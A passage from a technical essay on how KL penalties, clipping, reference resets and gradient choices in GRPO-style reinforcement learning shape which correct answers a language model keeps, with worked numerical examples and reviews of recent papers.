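Two recipes with the same β can penalise the same movement very differently, so the first thing to check is whether the trainer sums or averages the penalty over tokens. For the 10,000-token trace above, a summed penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.5. If the trainer averages the divergence over tokens before subtracting it from the reward for the whole answer, the penalty is 0.00005, which is equivalent to using a coefficient of one ten-millionth in the theorem.

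Averaging does not always have this effect. In the usual form of GRPO, the reward term and the KL term are both inside a sum over tokens, and the trainer divides the whole sum by the length of the answer. This keeps the balance between reward and penalty the same within one answer but changes the weight of one answer against another. Liu and colleagues show that each token of a short correct answer gets a larger push than each token of a long one. If one correct answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, the push per token is four times as strong for the first. Training can therefore favour short correct answers even though the outcome reward is the same for both. Among incorrect answers, the bias favours long ones. Liu and colleagues remove the division by length, while DAPO and Magistral divide by the combined length of the answers instead. Reading the code as well as the formula is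 useful because Liu and colleagues found that several popular PPO implementations divide by length although the published PPO objective does not.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also changes the balance between reward and penalty. For a prompt with success rate p, that deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward term and leaves the penalty unchanged. A reported penalty coefficient of 0.001 then acts like 0.0005 on a prompt with a 50% success rate, like 0.0003 at 10%, and like 0.0001 at 1% or 99%. The balance therefore differs between prompts and changes as the model improves.

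The hardest problem to spot is in the estimate of the divergence itself. A trainer can't sum over all possible texts, so it computes some formula on the sampled ones and averages. A formula may have the right average and still push the model in the wrong direction, because the trainer differentiates it while treating the samples as fixed. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference, three formulas are common:

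| Formula for a sampled text | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π₀) | KL(π, π₀) | Zero |
| ½ [log(π/π₀)]², called k2 | Not KL(π, π₀) in general | That of KL(π, π₀) |
| π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, called k3 | KL(π, π₀) | That of KL(π₀, π) |

The entries assume that the samples come from the current model. GRPO uses the third formula. Its average is correct because π₀/π averages to one over texts drawn from π, which cancels the −1 and leaves the divergence. Its derivative for one text is (1 − π₀/π) times the derivative of log π. Averaged over π, the first part vanishes because probabilities sum to one. This leaves −Σ π₀ ∇log π, the gradient of KL(π₀, π), which is the divergence in the opposite order. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out this reversal and adds that even the value is correct only if the samples come from the current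 model. When a trainer makes 16 updates from one batch, the samples meet this condition only for the first update.

The reversal changes the optimum. Treat the whole answer as one action, leave the rewards undivided, and maximise the expected reward minus β KL(π₀, π). The solution is

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is not the tilted distribution, since the exponential has gone. Take a question that the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, and set β to 0.1. The tilted distribution is right 99.96% of the time, but this one only 91.1%. At a β of 0.001 it is right about 99.9% of the time, so for the small coefficients now in use the difference in target accuracy hardly matters. Like the tilt, the formula treats all correct texts equally, so at its exact optimum the wrong gradient still preserves the base model's ratios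 among them.

The squared formula has the intended gradient. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising it on the model's own samples is equivalent to minimising KL(π, π₀). The paper builds on this with a method that keeps an explicit penalty and trains β log(π/π₀) to match how much better than expected an answer scored. The first formula in the table is useless in the loss but correct in the reward, where the trainer multiplies it by the gradient of log π instead of differentiating it.

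The placement of the penalty also affects answer length. In the PPO versions used for RLHF, each token's penalty is part of the reward, so the penalties on later tokens also count against an early one. Suppose a token opens a 1,000-token passage of checking that departs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token. With the penalty in the reward and β at 0.001, the passage's penalties add up to 0.05 of a reward point, all of which counts against the opening token. With the penalty in the loss, only the opening token's own departure counts against it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a drawback of putting the penalty in the reward, which may implicitly penalise long answers and keep them from growing. For the conditioning view, however, putting the penalty in the loss is the drawback, because the theorem's penalty is the full divergence between distributions over texts, which includes those later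 departures.

### What clipping limits

A recipe without a KL penalty usually still has clipping, but clipping is not a substitute for the penalty because it limits only the movement within a batch. With a clipping margin of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one batch. If every batch pushed it to the limit, it would pass 90% in 25 batches. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run contained 650 batches, each with 8,192 answers and 16 updates.

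The margin can also be too wide to restrict much. DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. Taken literally, this lets a token become eleven times as probable within one batch, and the lower limit of 1 − 10 = −9 never applies because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that smaller margins cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones risked instability.

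Clipping has no effect on the policy in Hu and colleagues' training because they make only one update from each batch. The new and old probabilities are therefore equal when they compute the update, and every ratio is one. They also use no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so only the small learning rate, the limited number of updates and the use of the model's own samples keep the model near its starting point.

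Clipping can work against the base model's proportions. *DAPO* notes that with a margin of 0.2, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is effectively unlimited because its ceiling would be 108%. Rare tokens therefore gain probability more slowly than common ones. For this reason, DAPO raises the upper margin to 0.28. It keeps the lower margin at 0.2 because a wider one would let some tokens' probabilities fall to zero. Mistral adjusted its upper margin between 0.26 and 0.28 during the run to keep entropy stable. These settings preserve variety, but they don't refer to what the base model would have written.

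### Testing whether a stronger penalty helps

*ARMOR* tests whether a KL penalty can prevent a decline late in a run. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was about to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference, with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Without a penalty, the score dropped at once. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

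Huang and colleagues measured the divergence in both orders after 100 further steps. Larger coefficients sharply reduced KL(π, reference), but KL(reference, π), which is large when the model has stopped writing things the reference would write, fell much more slowly. They attribute this to the order of the divergence in the penalty, which penalizes omissions only weakly. That can't be the whole explanation, because their main experiments used the k3 formula, whose average gradient is that of KL(reference, π), and the results were similar with k2. Sampling probably matters more. The k3 formula produces large corrections only on texts that the model has become unlikely to write, and if the model now uses a method in only one answer in 100,000, a group of 16 answers will almost never include it.

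They used the best checkpoint so far as the reference. When they penalised distance from the base model instead, performance quickly got worse. For this model, staying close to the base model conflicted with keeping the ability gained during training.

To fix this, they remove the penalty and add to each group one correct answer sampled from the reference model. They also compute the updates for a mixture of the current model and the reference. With these changes, the score kept improving over longer runs. The recipe has no KL coefficient to report, but it still uses a conditional distribution directly, because each added answer is a draw from the reference model conditioned on success. That reference model, though, has already had a long run of reinforcement learning.

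## Estimating how far a run has moved when it stops early or resets its reference

A run without a KL penalty has no coefficient to report. In an ideal case, it still moves through the tilted distributions between the base model and the filtered model, and the length of the run determines how far it moves. The same algebra shows how much weaker the penalty is than the reported coefficient suggests when the trainer resets the reference.

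### Conditioning in small steps

Suppose that each training step finds the best trade-off between reward and distance from the policy that the previous step produced. Write π_t for the policy after t steps. The next step maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where η sets the size of a step. After the first step, the base model no longer appears in this expression. But it is the familiar penalised objective with π_t as the reference and 1/η as the KL coefficient, so the theorem gives its maximum:

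π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z.

Every step multiplies a text's probability by the same factor, exp(η r(y)), and renormalises. After t steps, the result is

π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(ηt r(y)) / Z,

with a new constant Z. This is the tilted distribution for a β of 1/(ηt). That value is the run's effective coefficient: the β whose tilted distribution matches what the run has reached. Its inverse, ηt, is the total tilt. A short run therefore matches training with a strong penalty, and a long run matches training with a weak one.

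With an outcome reward, the total tilt is the rise in the log-odds of a correct answer. For example, going from a 40% success rate to 90% raises the odds from 2/3 to 9, so the total tilt is ln 13.5, or about 2.6, and the effective coefficient is its reciprocal, about 0.38. With η at 0.01, the run would need about 260 steps.

This procedure is called mirror ascent, and on a table of probabilities it is the same as the natural policy gradient, as *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) notes. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move, while natural gradient ascent measures it by how much the output distribution changes. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that with one adjustable number per option, a natural gradient step multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its advantage, which is how much better it does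 than the policy's average. When the only reward is for the whole text, that average is the same for every text, so renormalising cancels it and leaves the update above.

Müller and Cayci (2024) study the limit of infinitely small steps in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that an unpenalised natural gradient run stopped at time t produces exactly the optimal policy for a KL penalty with coefficient 1/t. If the run goes on forever, it converges to the policy nearest the start among those with the highest score. With an outcome reward, that policy is the filtered model, so this algorithm always converges to the same optimum, even though there are many.

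In the ideal case, the formal result extends to runs held back only by early stopping or by a limit on each step, provided that the limit on each step is a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that the result extends to such runs, and their doubt is justified for real runs, which depart from the ideal in several ways.

The ideal case also shows why a small explicit penalty may make little difference. With a penalty of strength β on distance from the base model, the tilt levels off at 1/β instead of growing without limit. Until then, it grows at its unpenalised rate multiplied by 1 − β × tilt. If β is 0.001, the penalty slows growth by only about a quarter of one per cent when the tilt is 2.6. This fits Mistral's view that its model would move far from its starting point with or without the penalty.

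### Adding up the resets

A reference reset is a larger step of the same kind. For the question that the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, a converged round at β = 0.455 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, so the first round ends at 50%. If the trainer then makes the result the new reference and trains to convergence again, the second round ends at 90%, and a third ends at 98.8%. Reaching 90% in a single round from the original base model would require half the β, or 0.228. In general, m converged rounds at β, with a reset between rounds, give the same distribution as one round at β/m.

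With the lenient grader, each reset adds another inspection, and a text must pass all of them. An incorrect text passes one inspection with probability 1/9 and two with probability 1/81. A reader commenting on the online version of the work by Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training with a weak penalty might be like Bayesian updating on a dataset with 50 copies of each example. Fifty converged rounds would fit that description exactly.

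A recipe with resets therefore constrains the policy less than its stated KL coefficient suggests. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, had 26 stretches between resets. If every stretch had converged at the stated coefficient of 0.001, the equivalent coefficient for the whole run would be about 0.00004. The difference hardly matters for a right-or-wrong reward, but it does matter when the reward is graded. If one of two correct answers scores 0.001 more than the other, one converged stretch multiplies its relative odds by 2.7, and 26 multiply them by about 2 × 10¹¹.

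Real rounds usually stop before they converge, so β/m describes the limit a recipe is heading toward rather than how far the run has moved. For example, if a run with a stated coefficient of 0.001 takes a prompt from 40% to 90%, its effective coefficient on that prompt is still 0.38.

Song and Zhu (2026) measured this gap in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on two small tasks: choosing which of eight safety tests to run next, and choosing the next of 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. Each choice had a preset reward. Training lasted eight rounds of four updates, with a β of 0.375 and a new reference each round. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so Song and Zhu could estimate the probability of every choice directly, from 4,096 samples per starting point.

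If every round had converged, the coefficient after eight rounds would have been 0.375/8, or about 0.047. The measured effective coefficients were about three times as large, at 0.14 for the safety tests and 0.16 for the physics problem. Song and Zhu attribute the gap to rounds that ended too early. Their other runs on the safety-test task support this, because the gap nearly closed when β was 1.5 or more, or when they increased the product of the learning rate and the number of steps per round eightfold.

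They also used the tilted distribution to predict how the probability of each choice would change from the initial model. The predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics problem, so the tilt explains a good part, but far from all, of what training did to these short choices. These results don't establish whether it does as well for long reasoning traces, where nobody can count how often each text occurs.

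Resets loosen the tie to the base model, but they may help a run stay on the tilted path. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that if each round ends close enough to its own target, the average reward approaches its maximum at the ideal rate. On most prompts, the best answers also stay at least half as probable as they were under the base model. The proof requires each round to be very accurate. If the base model gives a best answer 10% of the time and there are 26 rounds, each must end within about half a millionth of a nat of its target. This is a sufficient condition, so less accurate rounds may also work. The guarantee covers the total probability of the best answers, not the proportions among them.

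A strong penalty makes each round easier to solve because it keeps the target close to the reference. A single weakly penalised round has the same ideal result as many strongly penalised ones, but gradient ascent has to move the model further without guidance. Dymetman saw this effect in a toy model that could represent the filtered model exactly. Training with exact gradients at a small β still collapsed onto a few texts, and starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

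### What takes a real run off the path

Developers train language models with ordinary gradients, which raise the log-odds of success faster on some prompts than on others. In a lookup-table model with one correct and one incorrect entry for each prompt, trained in very small steps, an ideal step raises the log-odds equally on every prompt. An ordinary gradient step raises them in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate, so they rise about 25 times as fast on a prompt at 50% as on one at 1%. The table below compares one run of each kind, both just long enough to take a prompt from 40% to 90%.

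| Base success rate | After ideal steps | After ordinary gradient steps | Effective coefficient of the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 1.2% | 6.3 |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 0.38 |
| 40% | 90% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 98% | 94% | 0.72 |

The ideal run has an effective β of 0.38 on every prompt, but no single β fits the ordinary run. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces the difference in speed between prompts with 50% and 1% success rates from a factor of 25 to about five. But at a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and so produce no update.

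Ordinary gradients can also lower the probability of the best answer, which never happens on the ideal path. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case with a single prompt, exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer. The base model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time, yet training drives that answer's probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty from the base model does not prevent this if it is weak enough to allow a near-maximal reward eventually.

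Average reward and the probability of the best answer can move in opposite directions only when there are at least three levels of reward. With a right-or-wrong reward on one prompt, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so they must move together. With more levels they can diverge, because an ordinary gradient pushes each text in proportion to its current probability, and a common second-best answer can therefore gain probability faster than a rarer best one. The same proportionality also changes the relative probabilities of equally correct answers.

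Because its weights are shared, a network can't adjust each text's probability separately, so even a natural gradient step is approximate. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the step fits the advantages as closely as the network's adjustable directions allow. For a simple class of models, the tilt then follows the fitted values instead of the true ones. Suppose two correct answers both earn 1, but the fit gives one of them 0.2 more than the other at every step. Once the total tilt reaches 2.6, the ratio of their probabilities has changed by a factor of about 1.7. Shared weights can also speed up learning on hard prompts, if training on easier ones teaches a method that works on both.

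Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most developers use, rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a learning rate in a published recipe can't be converted into η.

Reusing samples also breaks the derivation, which averages over the current policy's own texts. When training *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek split each large batch of answers across several updates. To keep training stable, it ignored low-scoring answers on which the current policy had moved too far from the policy that wrote them. As a result, some incorrect texts no longer receive the update that the ideal step would give them.

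### Estimating the coefficient on one prompt

To estimate the effective coefficient on a prompt, sample answers from the base model and the trained model and compute each success rate. The coefficient is one divided by the rise in log-odds between the two rates, which is the formula for choosing a β with the trained model's rate as the target. Use the same prompt format for both models and a sampling temperature of 1, because Song and Zhu found that a lower temperature raised the average reward of the same trained checkpoints. With 256 samples from each model and success rates of 40% and 90%, the 95% interval for the rise in log-odds is about 2.1 to 3.1, which puts the coefficient between 0.32 and 0.47. If the base model never succeeds in the sample, or the trained model never fails, the data give only a bound on the coefficient. If the success rate fell, no positive β fits.

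The calculation has to be done prompt by prompt. If half the prompts start at a 10% success rate and half at 90%, and all receive a tilt of 2.2, they end at 50% and 98.8%, so the average rises from 50% to 74%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a coefficient of 0.94, about twice the true value of 0.455.

A similar coefficient on every prompt would be some evidence that the run tilted success rates uniformly, but it would not show whether the run preserved the ratios among correct answers. The formula gives exactly one β for any rise in the success rate on a prompt, however the run changed the probabilities of individual answers. A model that repeats one memorised correct solution 90% of the time has the same effective coefficient, 0.38, as one that reaches 90% success while keeping the base model's correct solutions in proportion.

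The calibration that Song and Zhu used also depends on the rest of the distribution. On the tilted path, the gain in total tilt between two checkpoints equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, divided by the gain in average reward. For the ideal move from 40% to 90%, the sum is 1.30 nats and the gain is 0.5, which again gives 2.6. Suppose the trained model instead reaches 90% with long traces that put it 500 nats from the base model. The same division gives a tilt of at least 1,000. With an outcome reward, the two estimates agree only if the trained model is the tilted distribution, so a β of 0.38 would describe this model's success rate but not its texts.

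## Finding out which correct answers survive training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, every model that is always right gets the same score, so the training algorithm determines which correct answers become more common. One theorem implies that ordinary reinforcement learning ends at the filtered model, which keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, whenever the network can represent it. But in a calculation with only three possible answers, ordinary gradient ascent departs from those proportions at the first step.

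### The theorem that training finds the nearest successful model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation for why a model loses fewer of its earlier skills in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. They argue that many different models would succeed at a new task, and that reinforcement learning favours the ones closest to the base model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the answers the trainer supplies, which may be far from what the base model would produce.

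Their theorem covers a finite set of possible answers and a right-or-wrong reward. Let Π be the set of distributions the model can represent, and suppose Π is convex. Then, under some regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct member of Π with the smallest KL(π, π₀), where π₀ is the starting model. If Π contains the filtered model, training converges to the filtered model.

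The proof replaces training with two alternating steps:

1. Remove the incorrect answers from the current model π_t and rescale the rest. The result, q_t, is the always-correct distribution closest to π_t.
2. Fit the model to q_t by choosing the π in Π with the smallest KL(q_t, π). This becomes π_{t+1}.

This procedure relates to real training because a policy gradient step, averaged over samples, points in the same direction as one gradient step on the fit in step 2. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions a neural network can represent don't have the geometry the proof requires, which may prevent exact convergence.

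Their experiments support the broader claim about forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, using GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, groups of 64 answers and no KL term. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply for mathematics. On the chemistry task, a simpler algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the base model as GRPO did, while two methods that used answers from other sources moved further from it. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to matter more than making wrong answers less likely.

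Training language models to convergence takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small test. They trained a three-layer network to label images of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. On the digit task, any digit of the right parity (odd or even) counted as correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL(base, trained), measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the same kind of curve in the language models.

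The digit task is simple enough that the nearest always-correct distribution, the filtered model, can be computed exactly. For each image, it is the base network's prediction with the wrong-parity labels removed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network by supervised learning on labels drawn from this distribution, and it forgot less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. This supports the link between KL divergence and forgetting, but it counts against the theorem as a description of actual training. If KL divergence predicts forgetting, the networks trained by reinforcement learning had not reached the filtered model, even in a task with only ten labels.

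Low forgetting is also weak evidence that a language model is near the filtered model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the initial model's own correct answers, which are samples from the filtered model. By the reasoning above, this should cause very little forgetting, but it caused more than GRPO did. One possible reason is that two passes over a limited set of samples teach a network those particular texts rather than the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then fell short on the new task. KL divergence from the initial model did not always predict forgetting in these experiments. GRPO caused similar forgetting with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with none, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

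### Three answers under exact gradient ascent

The following example is not from any of these papers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B are correct, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and C is wrong, with a probability of 60%. The model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. If w is the exponential of an answer's logit, the answer's probability is its w divided by the sum of all three w's. Conditioning on success would keep A three times as likely as B.

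Now raise the expected reward by exact gradient ascent in very small steps, with no sampling and no penalty. Each logit moves at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. If s is the success rate, the advantage is 1 − s for a correct answer and −s for the wrong one:

- A's logit rises at p_A(1 − s).
- B's logit rises at p_B(1 − s).
- C's logit falls at p_C·s, which equals (1 − s)s.

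These rates sum to zero, so the product w_A·w_B·w_C is constant. 1/w_A and 1/w_B both fall at the rate (1 − s) divided by the sum of the weights, so 1/w_A − 1/w_B is also constant. If the weights start equal to the probabilities, the product is 0.018 and the difference is −6.67. These two constants and a chosen success rate determine all three probabilities.

| Success rate | A | B | B under conditioning | Ratio of A to B |
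|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3 |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 8 |
| 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 24.8% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 25.0% | 74 |

B's probability rises slightly at first and returns to its starting value by the time the model answers correctly 90% of the time. It then falls towards zero, even though B is a correct answer that receives full reward throughout.

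A grows faster because its logit initially rises three times as fast as B's. The ratio of their probabilities would stay constant only if both logits rose equally, since adding the same amount to two logits multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The model writes A three times as often, so A receives three times as much reinforcement, which makes A still more common and widens the gap in reinforcement. Because of the conserved difference, w_B can't exceed 1/6.67, or 0.15, however large w_A becomes. This limit is one and a half times B's starting value.

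Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under this kind of training, the log of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their values of probability times advantage. They conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. But it can be slow enough that two correct answers that start out almost equally common both survive a run that stops at a realistic success rate. For example, if A and B start at 21% and 19%, they reach 62% and 37% when the model is right 99% of the time. Conditioning would give 52% and 47%.

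The example is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does. At 90% success, the model in the table is 0.61 nats from the base model. The tilted distribution with the same success rate is 0.55 nats away, and a model trained by supervised fine-tuning to write only B would be 1.80 nats away. So ordinary gradient ascent can end up fairly near the base model and still give B less than half the probability that conditioning would.

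A small penalty barely changes this. At 99% success, the reward alone pushes A's logit up 24 times as fast as B's. A penalty with a β of 0.001 pulls the model slightly back towards the base model, which lowers this to about 20 times. With exact gradients, the penalty would eventually restore the three-to-one ratio, but only after the model had made almost no mistakes for a very long time.

A language model has no separate logit for each answer, so these numbers don't predict the size of the effect in a real run. The same algebra applies to a single token that commits the model to method A or method B, if the logits at that point can move independently. Shared weights could strengthen or weaken the effect.

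### Why the theorem misses the effect

In the theorem's idealised procedure, the model fits q_t completely before q_t changes. In the three-answer case, the first target is A at 75% and B at 25%. A gradual fit to that target would also raise A too fast at first, but the gradient would lower A again once it exceeded 75%. An exact fit produces the filtered model in a single round.

Actual policy gradient training takes one small step towards the target and then samples from the new model, which amounts to computing a new target. After the first step, the ratio of A to B is slightly above three, and the next target has this new ratio. The procedure never uses the original ratio of three to one again, so the small errors accumulate.

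Shenfeld and colleagues allow for inexact fits, and state in their appendix that the limit is unchanged as long as the errors add up to a finite total. The three-answer case is a counterexample. Suppose the first fit stops at 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, and every later fit is exact. The total error is finite, at about 0.18 nats, but each later round preserves the eight-to-one ratio between the correct answers, so the model never returns to three to one.

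The natural gradient, which produces the ideal path described in the previous section, avoids the problem by canceling the factor of probability in each logit's movement. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) derives the update for a model with one logit per answer. With no penalty, each logit moves by its answer's reward minus the unweighted average reward over all possible answers. The logits of all correct answers therefore rise by the same amount, which preserves the ratios between their probabilities.

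The objective allows collapse but doesn't cause it on its own. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that maximising reward without a penalty "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse". Both statements are too strong for right-or-wrong rewards, because exact natural gradient ascent maximises the same reward and ends at the filtered model.

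This is hard to do with samples. In the sampled version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the trainer divides each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, so it multiplies the reward for a one-in-a-million answer by a million. Ordinary gradients are much less noisy, but they favour common answers.

### Collapse when the penalty is small but not zero

Dymetman tested a small penalty in a model simple enough that every quantity can be computed exactly. Each text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible texts are correct. The base model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones and produces a correct text about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first, and it can't represent the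 filtered model.

With a β of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the texts 000, 111 and 222, which a model can write by copying the previous token. With a β of 0.1, the text 000 alone had 97%, and at 0.01 it had 99.6%. The entropy of the whole distribution fell from about 3.1 nats near the base model to about 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. The six correct texts that are hard for this model have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, but almost none after training.

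Dymetman points out that the same restricted model could come much closer to the filtered model. When he minimised KL(filtered, π) directly, the forward divergence was about 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed model. But the closer model was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. A model with this restriction has to trade accuracy against coverage of the correct texts, and at small β the objective strongly favours accuracy. A transformer can use all the earlier text, so it doesn't have this restriction, though it may have others.

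Training also collapsed when the model could represent the filtered model exactly, so a restricted model is not the only cause of collapse. The collapse was much smaller when training started at a moderate β. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the steep early gain in accuracy, which moves the model towards a single text before the penalty has much effect.

The three-answer example shows how a gradual start helps. Suppose the first stage uses a β of 0.38 and converges. The model is then right 90% of the time, with A at 67.5% and B at 22.5%, still a ratio of three to one. If the trainer then removes the penalty and continues by ordinary gradient ascent to 99% accuracy, B ends at 11.9%. Without the first stage, B ends at 4.0%, and conditioning would give 24.8%. The first stage achieves much of the gain in accuracy without changing the ratio, so ordinary ascent distorts it less.

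### Correct answers that a small group misses

So far every gradient has been exact. A real trainer sees only the answers it samples, often eight or sixteen per prompt. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing any example of a particular rare correct answer. If μ is the success rate, τ is the probability of the rare answer and N is the group size, the chance is

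(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that the rare answer doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from those. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, and a correct answer with a probability of 1%, the formula gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
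|---|---|
| 2 | 49% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 128 | 28% |

Groups of the usual size are the most likely to produce an update without including the rare correct answer, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include that answer. Plyusov and colleagues also prove that one such update can lower the total probability of the correct answers missing from the group while raising the overall success rate.

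This doesn't add a second systematic bias against rare answers. If the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the average update over all the groups it might have drawn still follows the ordinary gradient. A rare answer usually loses a little probability and occasionally gains a lot. But a run draws only one sequence of groups, and losses can become permanent, because the model may never again sample an answer that has become very rare by chance.

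Plyusov and colleagues simulated the process with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The success rate rose for every group size, but middle-sized groups concentrated the probability on far fewer correct answers than small or very large ones. To measure what survived, they took the correct answers whose probability was at or above its starting level and calculated the share of the original correct probability that those answers held. This standard is looser than conditioning because it doesn't require the ratios between correct answers to stay the same. The three-answer model at 90% success would get a perfect score because B is back at 10%, even though its ratio to A has changed from a third to an eighth.

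They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with group sizes from 2 to 32 and tracked a fixed set of correct solutions to which the base model gave low probability. The average negative log-likelihood of these solutions, which goes up as texts become less probable, rose at every group size, for example by 0.19 with groups of 2, 0.68 with groups of 8 and 0.52 with groups of 32. This is the opposite of what conditioning would do, since any tilt towards correct answers should raise the probability of every one of these solutions. The rise with groups of 2 was probably small because those runs changed the model little.

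Their proposed fix, F-GRPO, reduces the weight of groups in which most answers are already correct. With groups of 8, it cut the rise from 0.68 to 0.46. In the three-answer example with exact gradients, a weight that depends only on the success rate would change the speed of training but not its path, so B would still have 4.0% at 99% success. The method can limit how much a run trains on prompts it has nearly solved, but it cannot restore the base model's ratios.

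### Aiming at the filtered model directly

A more direct remedy is to stop the target from moving. The trainer can keep the base model's filtered distribution as the target throughout and minimise KL(filtered, π). Dymetman traces this approach to work he published with Muhammad Khalifa and Hady Elsahar in 2021. The trainer can still learn from the current model's samples if it gives each correct answer y the weight

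π₀(y) / (A·π(y)),

where A here stands for the base model's success rate on the prompt. An answer that the current model writes too seldom, compared with the filtered model, has a weight above one, and an answer that it writes too often has a weight below one.

The next table compares this with the other updates at the point in the three-answer example where ordinary training has reached 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. Each number is the average push on a logit, and only the signs and the proportions within a row matter.

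| Update | A | B | C | Final split between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.09 | All A |
| Natural gradient | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 | 89 to 11, as now |
| Reward divided by the answer's probability | −0.60 | +0.80 | −0.20 | 50 to 50 |
| Minimising KL(filtered, π) | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 | 75 to 25 |

Only the last update restores the base model's ratio after something has changed it. The natural gradient preserves the current ratio, so it must be used from the start to keep the base model's.

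The third row is the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose. They estimate an answer's probability from its frequency in the group and divide its reward by that estimate. In a small grid world with several equally good destinations, GRPO settled on one of them and the modified version visited them all. But the modified version aims to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so if rewards are simply right or wrong, every correct answer becomes equally common. This prevents collapse by replacing the base model's preferences with an even spread, so the trained model would not be the base model conditioned on success either. The trainer also has to decide which texts count as the same answer.

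TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already blamed the update rule. They proposed a different advantage, under which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed amount from its starting point. In their experiments beyond lookup tables, the policy didn't collapse, but it was unclear whether training converged.

People use "forward KL" both for reversing the order of the divergence in the penalty and for minimising KL(filtered, π), but these are different changes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the order of the divergence in the penalty determines the objective's family of target distributions, and that reversing it doesn't simply make training cover more answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, the targets for both orders keep the base model's ratios among correct answers, so B's decline in the three-answer example must come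 from the path of training.

Minimising KL(filtered, π) has drawbacks that help explain why it isn't standard. The trainer needs the base model's probability for every sampled answer and an estimate of the base model's success rate on every prompt. The weights can also vary enormously for long texts. If the current model's log-probability for a 5,000-token answer is 0.01 nats per token higher than the base model's, that answer's weight shrinks by a factor of e^50. Dymetman accepts that the method needs samples from the filtered model or a good approximation to it.

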